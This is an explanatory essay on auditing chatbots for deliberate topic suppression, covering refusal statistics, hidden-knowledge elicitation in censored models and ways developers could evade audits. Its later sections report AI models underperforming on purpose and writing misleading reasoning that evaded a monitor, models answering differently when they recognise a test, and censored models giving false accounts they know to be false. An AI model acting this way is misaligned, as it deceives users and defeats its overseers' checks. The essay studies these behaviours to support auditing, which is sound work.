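Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, without any announcement from OpenAI. Its refusals on all topics rose only from 3.6% to 5.1%, so the increase on this topic was about 38 points larger. A general increase in caution is therefore a poor explanation. Refusals also stayed fairly stable on related topics about other countries, which are a closer control.

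This evidence is weak because the researchers collected only about ten articles per topic, so the rise is probably from two refused articles to six. Even if four articles switched to refusal and none switched back, all four would switch in the same direction one time in eight by chance, assuming either direction was equally likely. With 421 topics, chance will also produce a jump somewhere. Dima and colleagues, who compare features of a model's writing such as sentiment and vocabulary, face the same problem and use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests. For 421 topics, this lowers the usual 5% threshold to about 0.012%, far stricter than one in eight.

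The starting point is also unreliable because the August 18 round was incomplete, with 2,650 results instead of the usual 3,774. There are presumably more results than articles because an article counts once for each topic it belongs to. Incomplete rounds can be misleading. For example, DeepSeek's English refusal rate rose from 2.5% to 4.7% in late August, even though the number of refusals fell from 96 to 69, because that round had only 1,480 results. An auditor should compare only the articles included in both rounds.

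The other shift concerned abortion. In the round dated September 2, GPT-5 refused 20% of the articles on the subject, up from none. The refused articles were "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%.

Dai and colleagues followed this up by sending GPT-4.1 four of the articles 100 times each:

| Article | Explicit refusals out of 100 | In the regular rounds |
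|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 | Refused |
| Abortion | 88 | Newly refused |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 | Not refused before |
| Skilled worker (control) | 0 | Not refused |

The control article shows that GPT-4.1 had not stopped repeating texts altogether. The result for "Anti-abortion movements" is harder to interpret because AI Watchman tests each article only once per round. An article that the model refuses 75% of the time will still be repeated in about one round in four, so its result can switch from "answered" to "refused" even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-4.1 was especially inconsistent. It sometimes refused and sometimes repeated 173 articles, compared with seven for DeepSeek in English.

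Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. That is reasonable for GPT-4.1, but all 100 repeats date from after the suspected change, and nobody can now collect a matching set from before it. The repeats also add no evidence for GPT-5's shift, which still rests on two articles with one answer each.

Repeating queries in every regular round would solve this. But a full round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and repeating every query 100 times would cost 100 times as much. A smaller panel of 100 chosen articles, half of them controls, is affordable. Collecting 20 answers for each article would take 2,000 queries, fewer than one ordinary round.

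The choice of controls determines what the auditor can conclude about abortion. GPT-5's output gave "detailed medical instructions or dosages" as a reason for refusing. Suppose refusals on abortion rise from 5% to 35%. If refusals of articles about other prescription drugs rise from 5% to 33%, the double difference is only 2 points, and the model has probably become more careful about medicines in general. If refusals of those drug articles rise only to 7%, the double difference is 28 points, and the change is much more specific to abortion. A rule about medicines is a rather poor explanation for GPT-4.1's refusals of "Anti-abortion movements", since an article about political campaigns is unlikely to contain much dosage information.

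### Does the timing show the cause?

The abortion shift coincided with a debate in Texas, where legislators passed a bill on September 3 that lets private citizens sue distributors of abortion medication. The Israel shift came during heavy news coverage of ceasefire talks in Gaza. Dai and colleagues mention both events as possible reasons but say they can only speculate.

Such coincidences are easy to find because Pew chooses topics of public concern, and many of them are in the news in any given fortnight. A topic that jumps by chance will therefore often coincide with a related news story. An auditor can check how common such jumps are by counting the topics that moved just as sharply in weeks when nothing relevant had happened.

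The dates are also too coarse. A round takes about ten days, and AI Watchman labels every answer with the day the round finished, so some of the abortion refusals dated September 2 may be from August. Daily queries on a few topics, begun before a scheduled vote or court ruling, would show whether any change in the answers came before or after it.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints by log-probability in 2025 and flagged no change at any of them. They published August readings for GPT-4.1, so it was probably one of the 19. If it was, a large retraining of GPT-4.1 in late August is a less likely explanation for the Israel shift. But they set their alarm to ignore small changes, and it would also miss an instruction or filter that acted only on certain subjects.

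Even if auditors knew exactly when the behavior changed, several causes would remain possible. OpenAI might have reacted to the Texas bill, released a long-planned update in the same week, or tightened its rules on medical advice after an unrelated complaint. Outsiders could read the instruction behind Grok's change in February 2025, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen anything comparable for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.

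## Which signs separate targeted suppression from ignorance, inherited bias and noise?

An auditor who finds a pattern by comparing wordings, users, languages, models and versions still has to explain it. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion, for example, could come from a deliberate rule or from training that made the model too careful about medicine. Five explanations could account for most patterns of this kind, and they predict somewhat different signs.

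| Sign | Targeted suppression | Capability gap | Inherited bias | Over-broad safety training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable over paraphrases | Usually | Usually | Usually | Less so; alarming words matter | No |
| Sharp topic boundary | Often | No, knowledge fades gradually | Sometimes | No, similar topics suffer too | No |
| Repeated stock phrases | Often | Only "I don't know" | Slogans from the training text | Standard refusals | No |
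| Errors lean one way | Often | Only with a common misconception | Yes | Towards vagueness | No |
| Persists across languages | Often | Worse where text is scarce | Usually weaker | Often, but unevenly | No |
| Sudden onset | Possible | Only with a new model | Only with new training text | Possible | Yes, but it doesn't last |
| Success on equally obscure controls | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless the controls are as alarming | Same error rate on both |

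No sign is unique to targeted suppression, so an auditor has to look at several. Simply counting them would be a mistake. One filter can produce stable refusals, a stock phrase and a sharp boundary together, so finding all three may be hardly better evidence than finding one.

### A misleading case for each sign

If a model omits a fact in 38 of 40 wordings, the pattern is unlikely to be chance. Ignorance is still a plausible explanation, because a model that never read about a village flood will omit it however the auditor asks. An omission that changes with the wording could still come from a deliberate rule. For example, a filter that matches a name, like the one in ChatGPT, lets the same question through when the user misspells the name.

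Models usually know less about more obscure events. A model may know a war well, one of its battles less well and a skirmish hardly at all. It is therefore suspicious if a model describes a strike in detail but leaves out a shooting that took place during it. However, a model could have the same gap because censors deleted every article about the shooting from the text it learned from and left the rest.

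Identical wording in answers to different questions suggests a common source, but that source can be training text rather than a rule. When Waight and colleagues trained a Llama model on news scripted by the Chinese state, it began to deny that China is an autocracy and cited the "people's democracy", although nobody had written that reply for it. To distinguish a canned reply from a learned slogan, the auditor can search for the phrase in older public text and check whether the whole reply repeats or only the phrase.

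A model that is guessing death tolls should guess too high about as often as too low. If 18 of 20 wrong figures were too low, chance would be a poor explanation, since 20 coin tosses give 18 or more heads only about once in 5,000 tries. But the first reports of a disaster count only the bodies found so far, and much of the text about it dates from those days. A model may therefore underestimate deaths from earthquakes too, which makes earthquakes a useful control for massacres.

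Differences between a chatbot's answers in different languages can mislead when a government produces much of the text in one of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A chatbot could therefore give the official account only in Uyghur because of the text available in that language, rather than because of a rule for it.

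An overnight change in a model's answers under the same model name points to an instruction, a filter or an unannounced update. It can also come from the auditor's own tools. If the auditor uses a commercial model as the judge and the judge's developer updates it in June, the audited model may appear to become evasive then. Rescoring the archived May answers with the new judge would reveal the error.

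Control topics can fail in a similar way. Suppose the auditor takes the control questions from a published quiz but writes new ones for the suspected topic. The model may have memorised the quiz and so do better on the controls even if it isn't suppressing anything. The auditor should write new questions for both.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) makes the comparison with controls more systematic by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each test-taker is. A model that answers difficult questions but misses easy ones doesn't fit the estimates. In the study, models that deliberately underperformed on selected questions showed this misfit, while models that underperformed on everything mostly didn't. The method therefore suits topic-selective suppression, but inherited bias could also make a model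 miss easy questions on one topic.

### Does the model know what it leaves out?

If a model can state a fact in one setting but omits it in another, plain ignorance can't explain the omission. The repeat-this-text task rules out ignorance as an explanation by supplying the facts. Other tests try to show that the model already had them.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They generated 960 questions on 12 topics, such as Falun Gong and Xinjiang, and collected five answers to each from one of the models. They then took the 100 questions with the least accurate answers and used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for testing. An American model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied more than 1,500 facts for scoring, and a second model checked them.

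The Qwen models often made false claims about these subjects but sometimes answered correctly. Luck could explain an occasional correct answer to a yes-or-no question, but it is much less likely to explain a model naming the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters put up in Tiananmen Square.

The researchers then trained the models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The new examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

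An auditor without access to the weights can't retrain a model but can try a simpler method from the same study, which is to put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the test question. This also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Even ordinary chat examples helped, so the method may work partly by disrupting the model's tendency to refuse. An auditor should also try it on an invented massacre. If the model supplies details of that too, the details it gives about real events are poor evidence.

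Both Qwen models were also good at recognising their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the Qwen models judged nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. A model that had learned only the official account would have had little basis for judging that account false. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

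These results are strong evidence against ignorance, at least for the facts the models eventually gave, but weaker evidence of a deliberate rule. A model trained on both state media and foreign reporting might reproduce either account, depending on the prompt and on chance. The researchers describe the models as trained to censor, and the refusals support this because they resemble refusals of harmful requests. But the researchers did not see Alibaba's training instructions. They also chose questions that had drawn inaccurate answers, so the 26% doesn't show how much Qwen withholds in general.

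#### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

With reasoning models, an auditor can look for facts that appear in the visible reasoning but not in the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. They drew 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, which preserves censored Chinese articles, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one.

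Twelve prompts produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72, or 11% of the topics, the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the answer contained none. Neither result happened for 20 baseline topics, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

The 72 answers are a good place to look for suppression, but an answer can lack the keywords and still discuss a protest in other words. The baseline also has only 20 topics. If DeepSeek dropped the keywords for 11% of all topics, sensitive or not, a set of 20 would still contain no such case about one time in eleven. Many of the baseline topics are world-famous events, and their prompts lacked the phrase "in China", so they aren't well-matched controls.

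Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its output as the answer R1 should have given. For 52 of the 286 topics about specific events, V3's text contained the word "transparency" and R1's didn't. The difference could reflect suppression of a politically important idea, but V3 may have been reviewing the reasoning it received instead of answering the original question. The word most often missing from R1's answers was one for "review" or "comment", followed by "dimension", and a review would add such words even if R1 had suppressed nothing.

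#### Why visible reasoning is imperfect evidence

Suppression can begin before or during the reasoning. About a quarter of Qiu and colleagues' prompts on historical issues met their definition of censorship, yet R1's answers on history closely matched those V3 wrote from R1's reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that R1's reasoning had already strayed from the prompt. If so, comparing that reasoning with R1's answers would miss the suppression.

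A model's written reasoning can also be false. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) cites an experiment in which advanced models underperformed on purpose and wrote misleading reasoning to hide it. They evaded a monitor 16% to 36% of the time.

A dropped fact doesn't always indicate suppression, since a model may evaluate a claim as doubtful and omit it. Even an explicit remark about sensitivity can mislead. The online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* includes DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the removal of China's presidential term limits, produced with truthful examples in the prompt. The reasoning called this "a politically sensitive topic that requires careful handling", but the long answer that followed included the critics' warnings of strongman rule. An auditor who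 searched the reasoning for "sensitive" would have flagged the answer for suppression even though it was fairly complete.

### The below-chance test

Psychologists can test for feigned memory loss without access to a suspect's reasoning. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes asking a suspect questions about the crime, each with two equally plausible answers. A suspect with no memory of the crime has to guess and should get about half right, so one who gets far fewer right probably recognises the correct answers and avoids them.

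The same logic applies to a model that claims not to know about an event. On 60 questions with four options each, guessing gives an average of 15 correct answers. The chance of getting 5 or fewer is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

P(5 or fewer) = Σ C(60, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(60−k), for k = 0 to 5

C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 60 questions the model gets right. By guessing, a model would get exactly 5 right with probability 0.00072, exactly 4 with probability 0.00019, and 3 or fewer with probability 0.00005. The probability of 5 or fewer correct answers is therefore about 0.00096, or roughly one in a thousand, so guessing is a poor explanation for such a score. Refusals don't count as wrong answers here, because otherwise a model that refused 55 questions would "fail" the test without choosing a single false option.

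The probability of a score assuming that someone was guessing is easy to misread as the probability that they were guessing. Jelicic describes a murder suspect who claimed amnesia and got 14 of 20 two-option questions wrong. A guesser would get at least 14 wrong just under 6% of the time, and Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. That chance can't be calculated from the score alone, because it also depends on how common feigned amnesia is and on the other evidence, of which there was plenty in this case.

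#### Low scores with innocent causes

A common misconception can push a score below chance. If most people wrongly believe that a famous prisoner died in jail, a model may choose that answer every time, even with no hidden knowledge of the truth. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reports 15 questions that all 60 tested models got wrong, and attributes the failures to causes such as unclear wording and a need for specialist knowledge. If 60 models guessed independently on a four-option question, all of them would miss it about three times in 100 million, so the models evidently shared a tendency towards the wrong options.

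Inherited bias can also push a score below chance, because a model that learned a government's false account will keep choosing it. A below-chance score is therefore evidence against guessing, but not against biased training text. One check is to replace the popular false answer with a less familiar one. A model misled only by the popular answer should then score about 25% (chance) or better. If a model still avoids the correct option, deliberate avoidance becomes more likely, though a learned belief that directly contradicts the truth could have the same effect.

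The options alone may also reveal the correct answer. In Jelicic's case, ten psychologists who knew nothing about the crime chose the most plausible answer to each of 25 questions, and the examiners dropped five questions whose options weren't equally plausible. An auditor can run a similar check by showing a model the options without the question. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) uses this control. Ideally, a model should score close to chance on it.

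*Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* points out that a below-chance score on a hearing test can come from a technical or procedural error. Similarly, if an auditor's answer key is shifted by one letter, a model that answers every question correctly will score almost zero.

#### What happens when models underperform on purpose

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the test on three small models. Each was told to underperform deliberately, then answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 scores was below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest was 15.6%.

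Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama followed it, but by favouring options E and F regardless of which answer was correct. When Cacioli instead told the models to choose the least likely answer, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4%, so it was able to avoid correct answers even though the first instruction hadn't made it do so.

Cacioli then moved the options to different letters. Llama, when instructed to underperform, scored 72.1% if the correct answer was E and 4.3% if it was A. An auditor who happened to put most of the correct answers under A could therefore mistake avoidance of that letter for avoidance of correct answers. Auditors should spread the correct answers evenly over the positions, in random order.

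The test also misses many people who feign. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test catches 40% to 60% of them and clears about 95% of genuine cases. Many of the feigners it misses mix right and wrong answers to imitate guessing. A score of 15 out of 60 therefore doesn't show that a model is ignorant.

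### Testing 400 topics at once

If an auditor tests 400 topics and flags every one whose result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, the auditor will flag about 20 topics even if the model suppresses nothing. Reporting those 20 with a few vivid quotations would make the model look heavily censored.

With 400 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125%. A topic with 5 correct answers out of 60 wouldn't be flagged, because the chance of a score that low is about 0.096%. It would need 3 or fewer. The correction makes a false alarm unlikely anywhere in the audit, but the audit will also miss milder suppression unless the auditor collects many more answers.

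A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the share of false alarms among the flagged topics. The auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest. The limit is 0.0125% for the first, twice that for the second, ten times that for the tenth, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value below its own limit and flags that topic and all those before it. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the flagged topics should be false alarms on average.

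Retesting flagged topics with new prompts is easier to explain to readers and often works well. Suppose the model suppresses 20 of the 400 topics, and each test catches 80% of suppressed topics but also flags 5% of normal ones. The first round flags about 16 suppressed topics and 19 normal ones, so more than half of the flagged topics are false alarms. Retesting those 35 topics with new prompts would flag about 13 of the suppressed topics and one of the normal ones.

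The second round of testing must use different answers from those that first made a topic look suspicious. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from one-word answers, chooses its questions with half of the samples and scores them with the other half. When the halves were swapped, only four of the first ten chosen questions stayed the same. An auditor's ten most suspicious topics may depend just as much on chance.

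Retesting with fresh prompts removes only the false alarms caused by chance. If the judge misclassifies a medical term as a refusal, or the control topic is too easy, the same error will recur in the retest, so the auditor has to fix those problems separately. The auditor should also publish the number of topics tested, including those that showed no sign of suppression.

### Calibration on known cases

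An auditor can measure how often a method is right by testing it on models whose condition is known. A colleague makes several copies of a model with downloadable weights. The colleague trains some copies to omit certain facts, gives others a hidden instruction or a filter, and gives the rest the same amount of extra training on harmless text. The auditor then runs the full audit on every copy without knowing which is which.

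The altered copies should include difficult cases, such as a model that omits one fact 30% of the time. A method that detects flat refusals in every copy may miss all of these cases. The harmless copies show how often the method raises a false alarm, but measuring that rate well takes many copies. If 20 harmless copies produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* sets its cut-off for suspicious patterns so that it wrongly flags 10% of genuine models. That may be acceptable for choosing models to examine more closely, but an auditor who applied the same rate to 400 topics would expect 40 false alarms.

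Casademunt and colleagues warn that planted behaviour may be unusually narrow and easy to detect, so testing a method on altered copies can overstate how well it works. They suggest censored Chinese models as a more realistic test, but the evidence of suppression in those models comes from their outputs rather than from a record of what the developer did.

Finding clean models is just as hard. Casademunt and colleagues scored Kimi, Moonshot AI's model, high for honesty but still saw some signs of censorship. CEIAS often found that China-related content displaced Kimi's answers. An auditor who used Kimi as a clean model might mistake real detections for false alarms and set the threshold too high. Harmless copies avoid part of this problem, because the auditor can compare them with the original and look only for what the colleague added.

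### An invented case

Suppose a dam at a mine collapses and kills 140 people. Inspectors had warned the owner, Norrbeck, that the dam was unsafe. Years later, users notice that a chatbot describes the disaster without mentioning the warnings. An investor in Norrbeck also owns part of the chatbot's developer.

The auditor asks about the disaster in 40 wordings and compares it with five equally obscure dam collapses at other companies.

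| Sign | Result | What it argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Warnings missing from 36 of 40 answers (90%) | Chance |
| Boundary | Full answers about Norrbeck, the dam and the rescue, but not the warnings or the trial | Capability gap |
| Stock phrases | "The cause remains under review" in 22 answers | Chance |
| Leaning errors | 9 of 10 wrong death tolls are too low | Chance, plain ignorance |
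| Languages | Warnings missing about as often in Portuguese and Finnish | Inherited bias, but only weakly |
| Onset | In archived answers from March, warnings missing from 10 of 40; in April, from 36 | Capability gap, bias in the original training text |
| Controls | Warnings missing from 25% of answers about the other dams | Capability gap |

A reference model omits the warnings 25% of the time for both Norrbeck and the other dams, so the double difference is (90 − 25) − (25 − 25) = 65 points. When the auditor presents one of the chatbot's answers as another model's and asks what is wrong with it, the chatbot says the answer omits the inspectors' warnings. These results make chance and ignorance poor explanations.

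Over-broad safety training is harder to rule out. The developer's notes for the April update mention greater care with accusations against named people and companies. Four of the five control companies no longer exist, so a model trained to avoid defamation may be less cautious about them. The auditor therefore adds six disasters at companies that still exist and have sued newspapers to the controls. If the warnings are also missing from 90% of those answers, the chatbot is not singling out Norrbeck, but if they are missing from 25%, a rule about Norrbeck becomes much more likely.

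If the figure is 60%, general caution probably explains much of the gap. The remaining 30 points could come from a rule someone added about Norrbeck, or from the model having learned from news reports that Norrbeck sues more often than the others. No other company matches Norrbeck on every trait that might trigger a model's caution, so more controls can narrow the possibilities but may never identify the cause.

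Inherited bias also remains a possible explanation, despite the sudden change. The April version may have had extra training on a news archive from which publishers had withdrawn articles after letters from Norrbeck's lawyers. The model could have kept enough of the older reporting to detect the omission in an answer while usually giving the newer account. The phrase "the cause remains under review" may come from Norrbeck's press releases, which could have been in the training data without the developer choosing to include them. When Waight and colleagues traced Chinese state-coordinated text in a training dataset, only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, and the rest came from other websites that had spread the text.

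To test this explanation, the auditor could ask for harmless details that appeared only in the withdrawn articles, such as the inspectors' names. If the April version has lost those details too, missing articles are the more likely cause. If it gives the names but omits the warnings, a rule or a learned caution about accusations is more likely. An earlier version with downloadable weights would also help, but many developers don't publish one.

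#### From a rule to a purpose

Even if the auditor could show that a rule about Norrbeck existed, its purpose would still be uncertain. The investor might have asked for it, a lawyer might have added it after a complaint, or the developer might have bought a list of blocked accusations from another company without reading it. All three would be targeted suppression, since someone put the rule in place on purpose, but only the first would support the suspicion about the investor.

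Doctors face a similar problem when they judge whether a patient is feigning illness. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* describes criteria that require a substantial outside incentive as well as evidence from tests or from the patient's own account. They also require that no psychiatric, neurological or developmental condition fully explains the behaviour. In the Norrbeck case, the shared investor is an incentive and the double difference is test evidence, but the auditor hasn't excluded the other causes. An incentive alone is weak evidence, because almost any controversial topic has someone who would benefit from silence.

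Outsiders can also misread the purpose of a deliberate choice. *TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering Russian text by topic and excluding websites on blacklists of disinformation sources, whatever the language. Without this public explanation, outsiders could have mistaken thin answers about the war in Ukraine for an attempt to protect the Russian government, when the aim was to keep out its propaganda.

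## How could a developer defeat such an audit, and what can auditors do about it?

The auditor in the Norrbeck case assumed that the chatbot answered auditors the way it answered everyone else. A developer could try to make the chatbot answer auditors differently, or could keep the suppression too faint for an ordinary audit to detect. Each kind of evasion has a drawback for the developer and leaves some evidence.

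| Evasion | Cost to the developer | Trace | Auditor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special treatment of known auditors | Staff who could reveal it; some users mistaken for auditors | Same question, different answers on different accounts | Ordinary accounts, donated conversations |
| Good behaviour on published questions only | Small, but the list needs updating | Worse answers to equally hard new questions | Unpublished, renewed questions |
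| A different model for testers | Running two models | Different habits on the two endpoints | Tests for model substitution |
| Thin or irregular suppression | Most users still get the facts | A small gap in a large set of answers | More questions, spread over time |
| Suppression presented as caution or ignorance | Worse answers on harmless topics too | Facts that surface in other settings | Controls that are equally alarming or obscure |
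| Contract terms that bar testing | Distrust and bad publicity | The published terms | Volunteers, legal protection for research |

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares AI auditing to the American car industry, where manufacturers measure fuel economy themselves and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audits the figures. That industry also produced a well-documented case of cheating on a test.

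To certify a car's emissions, testers ran it on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. In its 2015 notice of violation to Volkswagen, the EPA described diesel cars whose software detected this test from inputs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

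Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy a year earlier, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

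The road test revealed the discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. It admitted to the cheating software only after regulators had retested the cars and made clear they would not approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation. Someone auditing a chatbot from outside can run a comparable test but can't withhold approval until the developer explains the results.

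### When the service recognises the auditor

The chatbot equivalent of a road test is to collect answers where ordinary people use the service. An auditor can spread the questions over many ordinary accounts, designed like the sock puppets described earlier and subject to the same legal limits. If 100 volunteers each ask ten of the questions during a normal week, no single account looks much like an auditor's. The auditor then asks the same questions from an account the developer knows about and compares the answers.

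Special treatment for auditors is hard to get right. A loose rule for recognising auditors would also give full answers to many ordinary users, while a strict one would miss some auditors. Employees also have to build and maintain the rule, and any of them could reveal it.

Conversations donated by users offer another check, because these users got their answers before any auditor was involved. The auditor can put the donated questions to the chatbot again from a known account, but should not select only the ones it refused. Suppose donors asked 400 questions about a topic and the chatbot refused 40 at random. If the auditor repeats only those 40, the chatbot will refuse about four, and the drop will look like special treatment. If the auditor repeats all 400, a service that treats everyone alike will again refuse about 40, and one that favours the auditor will refuse far fewer.

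A developer can also recognise an audit's questions rather than the person asking them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know an audit's questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A developer could do this with any published set of prompts, including CTGT's LineageEval.

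Suppose a model omits key facts from 5% of its answers to published questions and from 30% of its answers to new ones that are equally hard. The developer may have prepared the model for the published questions, or the model may have learned them unintentionally from the web, where such questions spread, sometimes with good answers attached. Either way, the published questions no longer show how the model treats the topic.

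Even unpublished questions don't stay secret for long, because the developer can record everything the auditor sends. Auditors should therefore write most of the questions anew for each round and repeat only a few, so that the rounds can be compared. Secrecy also makes the audit harder for others to check, so the auditor can deposit the questions with a third party before testing and publish them once they are no longer in use. Readers can then confirm that nobody swapped the questions after seeing the answers.

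#### When the model itself recognises a test

A language model may behave differently in a test even if nobody designed it to, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to do so. The model's training text contains exams, benchmark questions and descriptions of AI experiments, so it may answer more carefully when a prompt resembles them. A difference in behavior is therefore not enough evidence for an auditor to accuse the developer of evasion.

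To tell whether a system is responding to the auditor's account or to the wording of the prompts, the auditor can vary the two independently. A model normally doesn't see the account's name or payment details. If, with memory switched off, identical text consistently gets full answers on the auditor's known account and evasive ones on ordinary accounts, the service is probably treating the accounts differently.

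If exam-like wording gets full answers on every account and casual wording doesn't, the wording is triggering the full answers. The model may have learned this from its training data, or the developer may have trained it to do well on tests, and the outputs would look the same either way. Questions that read like an ordinary user's are the best protection against both, because they show what ordinary users get.

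### Is the tested model the one the public gets?

An audit of one endpoint reveals little about another that runs a different model. Such a mismatch can arise without any cheating, as when Perplexity tested one version of R1-1776 while its customers were getting another.

Auditors can adapt a method from the market for relays, which are companies that resell access to many developers' models through one API. A relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this. When asked to pick something at random, models choose some answers more often than others, and the test relies on these preferences differing from model to model.

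1. The auditor asks the developer's official service five simple questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor asks each one 1,000 times and stores the counts.
2. The auditor asks the relay the same questions 50 times each, which makes 250 requests.
3. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts and gives a p-value.
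4. The auditor combines the five p-values into one with the Cauchy combination test:

T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p)) over the five questions

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

This formula gives great weight to a single very small p-value. Suppose four questions show nothing unusual, with p-values of 0.5, and the fifth has a p-value of 0.0001, the lowest the method allows. The first four add nothing to the sum and the fifth adds about 3,183, so T is about 637 and the combined p-value is about 0.0005. A relay that recognised four of the questions and passed them to the genuine model would still fail because of the fifth, but one that recognised all five would pass.

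Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others. With 50 answers per question, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four advertised models whose accuracy they examined in detail, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

The test can also fail when the model hasn't changed. When Miao and colleagues added short instructions, such as to answer in lowercase, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was much less sensitive and passed at least 69% of the time under the smallest changes. A failed test therefore shows only that something differs. This is useful in an audit of suppression because a hidden instruction is one way to suppress a topic, but a harmless instruction can also make the test fail.

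A relay may also mix the genuine model with a substitute. In simulations, Miao and colleagues could estimate the substitute's share. For an even mixture, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and by less than 2 points with 500. But they assumed that the share was the same for every question. A developer that sent only questions on one political topic to a weaker model would break that assumption, and questions about colours would not reveal the substitution.

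The test also needs an endpoint the auditor can trust. For an audit of a relay, that endpoint is the developer's own service. But when the developer is the suspect, it controls both the endpoint it offers to auditors and the one it offers to the public. The auditor can still compare the two by having ordinary customers send the same questions to the public API with the same settings. Comparing an API with an app is harder, because the app's system prompt could make the test fail.

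Passing the test doesn't clear the developer, because the test, like the change-detection methods described earlier, can miss a filter on a single name.

### How many questions does thin suppression take?

A developer could suppress a topic in so few answers that an audit of normal size would miss it. The number of independent questions an auditor needs in each group, suspected topics and control topics, is approximately:

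n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates in the two groups. With the factor 7.85, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the assumed size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap.

| Suspected topics | Control topics | Questions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 36% refused | 4% refused | about 21 |
| 5% refused | 2% refused | about 585 |

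The second audit needs about 28 times as many questions, mainly because the gap is only 3 points instead of 32 and the formula squares it.

These figures assume that the answers are independent. If the auditor asks each question ten times and the answers to it have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the auditor needs about 3,740 answers per group instead of 585. A double difference also requires more questions, because the reference model's rates are uncertain too. If the reference model refuses 2% of questions on both kinds of topic, the auditor needs about 930 independent questions in each of the four groups, or about 3,700 in all.

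An audit that finds no refusals can still have missed a low refusal rate. A model that refuses 1% of questions will answer 300 independent ones without refusing any about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An auditor who gets 300 answers and no refusals can therefore conclude that the refusal rate is probably no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. If people asked the service a million such questions a year, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 refusals.

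If 97 of every 100 people who ask about a scandal still get the full story, the suppression is nearly useless to the developer for most purposes. It becomes useful when the few refusals all go to people who matter to the developer, such as voters in one district. The auditor should therefore also calculate the refusal rate for each group of users, which requires enough questions from each group.

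Brief suppression is a different problem because it can be strong while it lasts. If a chatbot refuses 36% of questions about a candidate in the week before an election, 21 independent questions per group would usually reveal it, but only if the auditor asks them that week. An auditor who tests on one random day in a 90-day period has about an 8% chance of choosing one of those seven days. Testing on one random day in every calendar week raises the chance to at least 75%, and the developer can't predict the days.

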